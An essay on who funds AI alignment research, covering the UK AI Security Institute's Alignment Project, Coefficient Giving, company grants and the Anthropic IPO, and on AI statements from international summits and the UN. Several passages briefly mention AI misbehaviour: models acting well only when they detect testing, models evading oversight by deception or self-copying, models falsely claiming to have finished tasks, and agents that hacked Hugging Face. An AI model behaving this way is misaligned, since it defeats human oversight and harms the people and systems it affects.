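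The recipients come from fields as different as economics and physics. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, wants to measure failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million requests. A company that tests it with 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, but if the public sends it 100 million requests a day, the model will give about 100. Statisticians in other fields have tools for estimating the chance of events this rare, and Jiang plans to apply them to language models.

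The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. In one part of their project, they are asking how choices about memory change a system's behaviour. Designers can make an AI system forget things, which they can't do with a human employee. For example, a shopping assistant that remembers every sale might learn which customers give in to pressure, while one that forgets would have less opportunity to learn this.

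Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on the training process. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, but many settings can perform equally well, and researchers struggle to predict which one the process will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. The project will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether researchers can use it to steer models toward aligned solutions. A more predictable training process may be no easier to steer.

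The team in Tübingen studies whether a model can detect that someone is testing it. If it can, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because the model may behave well only during tests. The fund also supports research on control.

Most of this research concerns whether systems behave dangerously or unpredictably, but other projects touch on whose wishes an AI should follow. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one, led by the statistician John Duchi, on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Better data would help establish what people want, but it would not settle whose preferences should count when people disagree.

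It is too early to judge the results. AISI announced the grants in February 2026 and expected projects to last a year by default, so many should still be running at the end of 2026.

### Who steers the money

Seven advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Five work at universities in North America: Yoshua Bengio at Montréal, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, Shafi Goldwasser at Berkeley, Andrea Lincoln at Boston University and Marcelo Mattar at New York University. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind, although Google is not among the project's backers. The project refers to a global consensus, but none of the advisers' listed employers is in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

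The advisers seem to influence what the fund looks for more than who gets the money. The government wrote in February that the board "led" the coalition, but under AISI's application rules advisers have no vote on grants. A review panel assesses the full proposals and a selection board decides. AISI's guidance to applicants doesn't name the members of either body, so outsiders can't check whether any of them are advisers.

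Influence over a fund's direction can still matter a good deal. Goldwasser and Lincoln, for instance, both praised the project for seeking provable guarantees, or mathematical proofs of how a system will behave. Someone who doubts that anyone can prove much about very large models might have steered the money elsewhere. However, AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment.

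Two of the advisers have connections that might affect their independence. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants, which it will use to develop an AI system with little tendency to pursue goals of its own. Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which later became the largest backer whose cash contribution is public. Neither fact shows that anyone acted improperly. Alignment is a small field, and people who know it well enough to advise a fund will often have ties to applicants or companies. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of the process, but when it announced LawZero's grant, it didn't explain how it had handled Bengio's.

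A common worry about company funding is that companies will avoid paying for research that could embarrass them. If a team proposed to show that a safety method used by one of the company backers doesn't work, AISI's rules would allow that company to give the proposal a low score and decline to fund it. Splitting the fund among separate backers offers some protection, since nothing in the published rules would stop AISI or a foundation from funding the project instead. How much protection depends on how much of the money comes from outside the companies, which is another reason the missing figures matter.

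OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of already-vetted projects that can receive money. The timing makes this fairly believable. Full proposals were due by 15 October 2025, and AISI planned to announce its decisions to applicants in November, three months before OpenAI's grant became public. Anthropic and AWS, however, were already backers when applications opened, and AISI's guidance doesn't reveal whether either scored any proposals.

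AISI's own staff probably had more influence over the outcome than any company. Research sponsors could not sit on the independent panel that judged full proposals, because AISI didn't want people to assess work they had helped to write. But the sponsors reviewed the short applications at the first stage, when about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications dropped out. AISI's timetable allowed a week for that review. The panel judged only the 101 proposals that remained. This arrangement limits favouritism toward particular teams, but if AISI's researchers shared a blind spot about which ideas were promising, the panel would have had little chance to correct it.

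### The second round

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute still told researchers to expect the promised second round that summer. By August it had replaced that notice with the statement that a similar programme was unlikely, and it gave no reason.

Money is one possible explanation. In February the government said the £27 million was available for research, but AISI now says it awarded that amount in the first round. If the first 60 projects used up the whole sum, a second round would have needed new contributions. AISI may also have changed its priorities, or it may have lacked the staff to run another competition, since its researchers had reviewed hundreds of applications and coached 101 teams.

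The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) directs researchers to its *Grants* page for news of other grants. In May 2026, the page described two older programmes. The Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI security, including cyberattacks and misuse, and the Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on risks to society and infrastructure. Neither replaces an alignment fund that offered up to £1 million per project. But much of the page dated from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what AISI planned next.

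The other backers may not have broken any promise. OpenAI, for example, described its grant as money for "the current round". A second round would have been stronger evidence of lasting commitment than the first, because the backers would have had to pay again without the publicity of a launch.

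## Who pays for alignment research

Most of the publicly reported funding for alignment research outside AI companies comes from American philanthropy, a large part of it from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. Governments pay much less, and what companies spend on their own alignment research is mostly unknown. Funders can share a responsibility without paying equal amounts, but it would be odd to call a field's funding shared if most of it depended on one donor.

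### What the figures cover

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker launched by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people and starting organisations. The grantmaker expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

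These totals cover AI safety in general, not just alignment. They include, for example, support for Epoch AI, which tracks how fast AI is progressing. Some of the money committed may also not have been spent yet. Epoch's latest grant of $68 million will last three years.

Companies often give computing credits instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per project for safety research on models that anyone can download. Credits pay for experiments but not salaries, and researchers have to spend them on the company's own service. They may also cost the company less than their face value.

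Some smaller programmes fund policy work more than alignment research. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invited proposals on how middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, can help make AI safer. One idea is for these countries to check, as neutral parties, whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement. The foundation expected to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The non-profit Foresight Institute offers grants, office space and computing power to projects in San Francisco and Berlin through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, but the projects cover science as well as safety.

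Britain's Safeguarded AI is the largest government alignment programme with a published budget. The £59 million programme, run by the research agency ARIA, funds tools for checking an AI system's actions against a mathematical model of the setting it works in, such as an electricity grid. If the model is accurate, engineers could prove that certain failures won't happen, but it is hard to accurately model anything as complicated as human society.

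The table converts pounds at $1.35. The rows overlap, so nobody should add them up.

| Funder | Type | Purpose | Amount | Form and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Mixed | Alignment and control | £27 million ($36 million) | Awarded; may include computing credits |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Government | Mathematical safety guarantees | £59 million ($80 million) | Budget for a programme lasting several years |
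| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Philanthropy | Wider AI safety | $351 million | Grants committed |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Philanthropy | Wider AI safety | Over $1 billion | Forecast for the year |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | Philanthropy | Alignment | $108 million, plus $52 million | Base committed; the rest conditional |
| Astralis Foundation | Philanthropy | Middle powers' role in AI safety | About $10 million | Planned grants |
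| OpenAI | Company | Alignment | £5.6 million ($7.6 million) | Cash grant through the Alignment Project |
| Amazon Web Services | Company | Alignment | Up to £5 million ($6.8 million) | Computing credits through the Alignment Project |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Company | Wider AI safety | Up to $50,000 per project | Computing credits; no total |

### A grant four times the size of the coalition's fund

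In 2026 Coefficient awarded $160 million (about £119 million), its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. That is more than four times the £27 million that the Alignment Project's backers raised together. Resolution says that $108 million is a base grant and that the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The base grant alone is about three times the Alignment Project's fund.

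The gap between philanthropy and government is even wider. Without OpenAI's share, the fund comes to about £21 million ($29 million), which is the most the three governments can have paid. Resolution's base grant, from a single funder, is almost four times that amount.

Resolution wants to use AI models to speed up theoretical research on alignment. Its researchers believe the best models can now make real progress on theory, and that theoretical work is easier to check than experiments designed only to raise a score. They hope either to become more confident that a method works or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. The base grant includes a small budget for funding other groups.

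Philanthropy can move faster than governments. Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, while the Alignment Project announced its grants more than six months after opening applications. Resolution also pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Irving's move is an example, whatever his reasons. A government that wants to lead an international effort on alignment now has to compete for researchers with the charities that support the effort, as well as with AI companies.

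Berger sees this as a division of labour. He argues that philanthropy can pay for public goods before governments are ready to regulate, and that some of the people it trains may later work for regulators. This makes sense if governments eventually take over, but less so if they free-ride on the charities instead.

### How much depends on one funder

In a count published in October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a tech culture researcher and critic of the AI safety movement, attributed about 71% of $2.9 billion in funding, or roughly $2.1 billion, to Coefficient.

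Her count mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projections, which can inflate the total. If Coefficient gives a non-profit $10 million and the non-profit passes $2 million of it to a university, counting both payments gives $12 million, although only $10 million entered the field. Projected money may also arrive late or not at all.

The amount in her estimate looks plausible against Coefficient's own figures, though. Its commitments for 2024 and 2025 and its forecast for 2026 total just over $1.5 billion, not counting grants from earlier years. The share is harder to check. If the $2.9 billion excludes AI companies' internal research, Coefficient's share of all alignment spending is lower than 71%, perhaps much lower.

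Coefficient also directs money from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that these donors supplied over $200 million of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts that year's giving at over $1 billion across all causes, so they may account for about a fifth. More such donors would make the field less dependent on one family's fortune, but they would add less diversity of judgement because the same staff would still recommend the grants.

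Those staff have a lot of discretion. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Giving staff this much discretion is a good way to back unusual ideas quickly. But if a handful of grantmakers are wrong about which research matters, few other funders are large enough to correct the mistake.

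Coefficient has also influenced who entered the field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for new researchers. Few other philanthropists were interested at the time, so the concentration of funding may be due more to their absence than to any wish by Coefficient to dominate. It still weakens the evidence for broad agreement, because twenty non-profits that call alignment urgent do not provide twenty independent opinions if most of them have the same funder.

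### Money from AI companies' shares

Philanthropic funding for alignment could soon grow a great deal, but much of the new money would come from the AI companies' own success. In September 2026 Berger discussed an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI would have about $370 billion to give away if both companies listed their shares. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. Only a small part would go to alignment, but even 1% of the $37 billion would be $370 million a year, more than twice Resolution's whole grant.

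Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on how much investors think frontier AI companies are worth. Anthropic has since held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It listed in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders say they will donate 80% of their shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offering price.

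Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effects of AI on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and reserves nothing for alignment. The company will own the fund outright, so the fund would be a weak source of money for critics of Anthropic.

The value of a pledge of shares rises and falls with the share price. If Anthropic lost 80% of its value, the founders' $112 billion would shrink to about $22 billion. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely such a fall is within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

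Another of Chen's commenters suggests that this may not matter, because funding would be worth less after a crash. If AI progress stalls, there is more time to solve alignment. If it speeds up, the companies become more valuable and safety funders have more money when they need it most. This argument is reasonable as long as share prices rise and fall with the danger, but they might not. American companies could collapse while Chinese developers carried on, or investors could lose money on systems that were still dangerous. Research teams also need steady salaries, and a group that breaks up in a bad year is hard to rebuild.

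It seems fair for people who got rich building AI to pay for making it safer. But unlike taxpayers, they decide how much to give and who gets it, and they can change their minds about much of the money.

### Conflicts of interest

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post on the groups that assess AI companies, uses the example of SaferAI, which rates companies on how they manage risk. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method. The post compares Tallinn's funding to an early investor in a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates the drug, and criticizes SaferAI for not publishing a conflict-of-interest policy.

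The post accepts that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest its ratings aren't simply friendly, but it objects to the funding arrangement whatever the ratings turn out to be. That seems right, since a reader can't tell from a rating whether it would have been harsher under a different funder. But Tallinn's donations are weak evidence that he wants lenient ratings, because an investor who was only trying to protect his shares could have funded no ratings at all.

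Coefficient Giving has more formal protections. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list relevant relationships and financial interests and update the list every year. Depending on how serious a conflict is, Coefficient may tell the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or replace the investigator. Staff may not trade shares on Coefficient's restricted list.

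In October 2026 Coefficient went further and committed to give any shares it receives from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that do safety work. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the purpose is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient funds.

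These measures work well when a grantmaker has a friend at a non-profit or a new investment gains value, but less well when donors already hold AI shares, because the commitment covers only future investments and the policy covers only staff. They also can't remove the effect of expected gifts. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives, whose donations could make it much larger. Berger replied that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

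One test of independence is whether a funder's grantees investigate powerful companies. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, about as much as the Alignment Project's total funding. Philanthropy therefore allowed a group to examine OpenAI without relying on OpenAI's money. Investigating Anthropic would be a harder test for Coefficient's grantees while Coefficient was courting Anthropic's shareholders.

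### The charge of a funded campaign

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, which documents hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They include Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She then put their combined spending at over $1 billion.

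Sacks is largely right that a few donors fund many of these groups, and Coefficient's own figures support his claim. This matters in politics because a legislator who hears the same warning from several non-profits may not realise that they share a funder, and would be right to want to know.

To support his claim that donors manufactured public distrust, Sacks would have to show that people became more worried because of the groups' campaigns, not because of their own experience with AI or what the companies say about it. He can't show this with a list of grants. Taking a grant also doesn't make someone insincere, since funders look for people who already agree with them. Coefficient began funding AI safety over a decade ago, when the subject seemed strange to most philanthropists and there was little public fear to exploit.

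Some versions of the charge also use doubtful numbers. In a 2026 report covered by the New York Post, the Bull Moose Project said that a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in pledges. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's coverage deceptive. The $5.9 billion is twice Weiss-Blatt's own total and probably includes a lot of money unrelated to AI. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion since 2011 for all purposes, including global health and farm animal welfare. The report's figure of $611 million for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations also combines campaign donations with research grants.

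Berger concedes something to Sacks in defending philanthropy. He told Smith that donors should support causes that have a strong ethical case but no obvious market, and that might not win a majority vote. This is a good reason to fund neglected research, but it is hard to reconcile with the UK government's claim of a growing consensus. If agreement were broad, governments could fund the research openly and would depend less on donors willing to back something unpopular.

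Political theorists have a related worry that applies even if every donor means well. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* brought Berger together with Rob Reich of Stanford in July 2026 to discuss what AI wealth means for democracy. Reich argues in *Just Giving* that large foundations turn private wealth into public influence with little accountability, but that they can justify their role by funding long-term experiments that governments and markets avoid. Alignment research fits that description well, but paying for political advocacy on AI is harder to justify this way.

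### Compared with spending on AI development

Even $1 billion a year is small next to what companies spend on building AI. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of Resolution's $160 million in three days and of the Alignment Project's £27 million in about 16 hours. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified and that Cape Fear Advisors cites in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Coefficient's AI safety commitments that year were about 1% of this, although OpenAI's costs include running its products as well as developing them. Future spending will be larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

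These comparisons leave out the alignment research that companies do themselves and count as development spending. Anthropic says it keeps research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) within the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Even a company reporting in good faith would find it difficult to separate safety spending from product spending. For example, an engineer might spend a month training a model to stop claiming that it has finished tasks it hasn't. Customers will pay for a model like that, and it is also a small step toward AI that doesn't deceive people. The company could record the month as safety, product development or half of each, and a rival could record the same work differently.

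Computing power is equally hard to divide between safety and product work, since one experiment can test a safety method and improve the next product. Companies also have reasons to present their spending differently to different audiences, because a high safety budget reassures governments but may worry investors who want faster growth. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety.

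A company could make its budget more informative by reporting only work with little commercial value, such as tests for hidden objectives, and by publishing the staff time and computing power it used. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can say who pays most for alignment. Anthropic would spend about $195 million a year on alignment if it devoted 1% of its research and development budget to it, well below Coefficient's AI safety commitments, but 5% would be nearly $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient expected to commit to all of AI safety in 2026.

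## What governments have signed and refused

Governments pay for only a small part of alignment research, but since 2023 they have signed a series of statements on the dangers of advanced AI. Signing takes little effort, so a signature is better evidence of a government's position when the text commits signatories to something definite and when governments that disagreed felt free to refuse.

### Four summits

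In November 2023 the UK government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. They agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also agreed that the developers of the most capable models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and that governments, companies, civil society and academia would all have to work together. In July 2025 the UK government named much the same sectors and added philanthropy.

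The Bletchley Declaration is still the best diplomatic evidence of global agreement about the risk, because it refers directly to alignment and its signatories included leading AI powers and several less-resourced states. But the United States signed it under President Biden, and the Trump administration has since taken a very different position.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced more detailed agreements, but fewer governments signed them. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The ministers described models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission. They also promised to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

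The French government broadened the agenda for the Paris summit of February 2025 to include jobs, energy use and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final statement. They called for safe and trustworthy AI but wrote nothing about alignment or loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

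India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and focused it on how AI could help development. Eighty-six countries, including the United States, China and Britain, and two international organisations supported the final declaration. It covers access to computing power, skills and AI for science, and its programmes are voluntary.

| Summit | Who signed | Notable refusals | Alignment or loss of control |
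|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China and UK | None | Names problems of control and alignment as a source of substantial risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and UK | China was not among the signatories | Safety in general terms |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK | China | Names models that evade human oversight |
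| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China and India | US and UK | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the US, China and UK | No leading AI power | None |

None of these texts is legally binding, though some led to action. The Bletchley signatories supported a review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

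About three times as many countries signed the New Delhi text as signed Bletchley's, but the New Delhi text does not mention the concern about control that Bletchley's signatories had raised. The hosts chose the topics, so signing a text about development does not mean that a country rejected that concern. Nor is the growing number of signatures evidence of a growing consensus on alignment, because the New Delhi signatories were agreeing to a text about something else.

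### The institutes and their names

The Seoul summit also led to a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They compare methods and test models together. In 2025, for example, members tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and whether the agents' behavior changed with the language people used.

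Much of this work is about the tests themselves. If two institutes examine the same model and only one finds it safe, neither government knows what to do with the results. The network can help resolve such disagreements, but it can't force a company to hand over a model or a government to act on the findings.

Since 2025, governments have been dropping "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain replaced it with "security" in February. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. He told the centre to test models for security risks and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In December the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,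 Evaluation and Science.

AISI launched the Alignment Project five months after dropping "safety" from its name, so the British name change is a poor guide to the institute's work on alignment. The American name change is more significant because it came with a new task that puts the centre at odds with anyone who wants international rules.

Members commit to less under the network's new name than they did under the old one. Governments can agree on how to measure a model's ability to deceive without agreeing that anyone should do something about it. This weaker commitment probably makes it easier for the United States to remain a member, which matters because most frontier companies are American. It also makes membership weaker evidence that a government considers alignment urgent.

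### What leaders told the United Nations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Some increase was inevitable because the 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but two-thirds of speakers is a lot for any subject. Shortly before the 2026 session, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, listed runaway AI among three existential threats.

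Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports what some of the speakers wanted, which a count of mentions can't show. Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil attacked technology companies for racing ahead and bypassing the UN. Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried that AI would deepen inequality. Donald Trump rejected international control altogether. The four presidents' speeches all count toward the 128, but Guterres's doesn't because he doesn't speak for a country. None of the reported positions was a request for more alignment research.

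The clearest demand from a group of governments was the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Norway and Finland launched on 21 September. Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official text published by Finland's president has 22 names, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the names represent 20 countries. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 20.

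A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries as well as the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the statement was open to new supporters, or someone may have counted 21 national leaders without noticing that two came from the same country.

The signatories want AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control. They suggest an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models reach agreed levels of capability. Australia and Canada, which both back the Alignment Project, signed the call, but Britain did not. France, Japan, India, the United States and China did not sign either.

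Most of the 20 countries use frontier AI but have no companies that build it. Their support is good evidence that many governments feel exposed to a risk they can't control. It does much less to solve the adoption problem. The outcome there depends on the developer that does the least, and nearly all the leading developers answer to governments that did not sign.

### The Security Council meeting

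On 23 September France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. AI agents had also broken into real computer systems that summer, so the members had recent cases to discuss.

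Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that none of them could contain the threat alone. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote technical ways of making AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

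Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that the systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and experts to warn one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

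Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, supported better reporting of incidents but warned against fear-based accounts of AI. He thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while everyone else went without, and he recommended open-source tools as a remedy. Open-source release is hard to combine with Bengio's licences, because a government can refuse a company a licence, but nobody can recall a model once it has been published for anyone to download.

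These requests mostly concern how to test, report and restrict dangerous systems. Bengio's point about making AI safe by design comes closest to the UK government's aim of expanding the field. The meeting is evidence that leading scientists and executives consider loss of control urgent, but only weak evidence that they see alignment research as an international duty.

Altman also said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them, with international cooperation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The US government rejected much of this at the same meeting.

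Other governments were more receptive. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, agreed with the executives that the world could not rely on them to prevent disaster. He promised that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the early atomic age and called for international regulation.

China also supported international cooperation, but of a different kind. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises its position as a call for shared global governance. The Associated Press reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked countries that form technology cliques and force others to take sides, and said every country should be free to choose its own AI. He also urged countries to promote open-source models, which many Chinese companies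 publish. China's call for shared governance is partly a demand that the United States stop restricting access to the technology, and everything China asked for could be granted without any developer becoming more careful.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, put human control first among the ways to reduce AI's risks. But he wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese report on the Security Council meeting. So governments can agree that people must control AI but disagree about whether countries owe each other that control.

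### The American case against global governance

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said he would encourage the technology rather than restrain it, while watching it closely and keeping America's lead safely and responsibly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that concerns about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a new global structure. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted allies to share in the benefits of American technology.

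The administration had been developing this case since 2025. AI could bring new medicines, cheaper goods and stronger defences, so governments that slow it down hurt the people who would have benefited. Vance also argued in Paris that when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House complained that international bodies had favoured burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards on facial recognition and surveillance.

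On this view, a global regulator would give power over American companies to officials whom American voters can't remove, and give rival states a say in how fast the United States may develop AI. An authoritarian government could sign the rules, ignore them in secret and overtake the countries that obeyed. The United States would do better to set its own rules and work directly with other governments on particular dangers.

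The worry about cheating is serious because, without a reliable way to measure alignment, a country that kept its promises could not be sure that others were doing the same. Amodei's proposal for verification partly addresses this problem, but a cautious government could not rely on the tools until they existed.

The American case is less convincing against the more modest requests. A common definition of an incident would not give any foreign official power over an American company. The objection barely applies to research funding either, since Britain, Canada and Australia set up the Alignment Project together without a global authority. Someone could agree with everything Kratsios told the Council and still want the United States to contribute.

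A government that won't accept international rules for its developers also has more reason to make its own. Trump has argued that the United States doesn't need new AI-specific regulations, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). But his administration reportedly asked that month to see new models before AISI did, which suggests the White House accepts that advanced models can be dangerous and wants to be the first to judge them.

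### Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping began a three-day state visit to the United States on the day of the Security Council meeting. By the end of the visit, the two countries had agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced both. The agreements were consistent with the position of the United States, which had objected to global governance but not to deals with individual governments.

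The round planned for November was to follow one held in September. China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under the US-China economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Government delegations from the two countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

Attaching the dialogue to trade talks gives it regular meetings and senior attention, but also ties AI safety to other disputes. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same summit dealt with American coal, supplies of rare earths and tariffs on $30 billion of goods. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue could easily stop too.

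Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wants the United States and China to be able to alert each other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of their AI models. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

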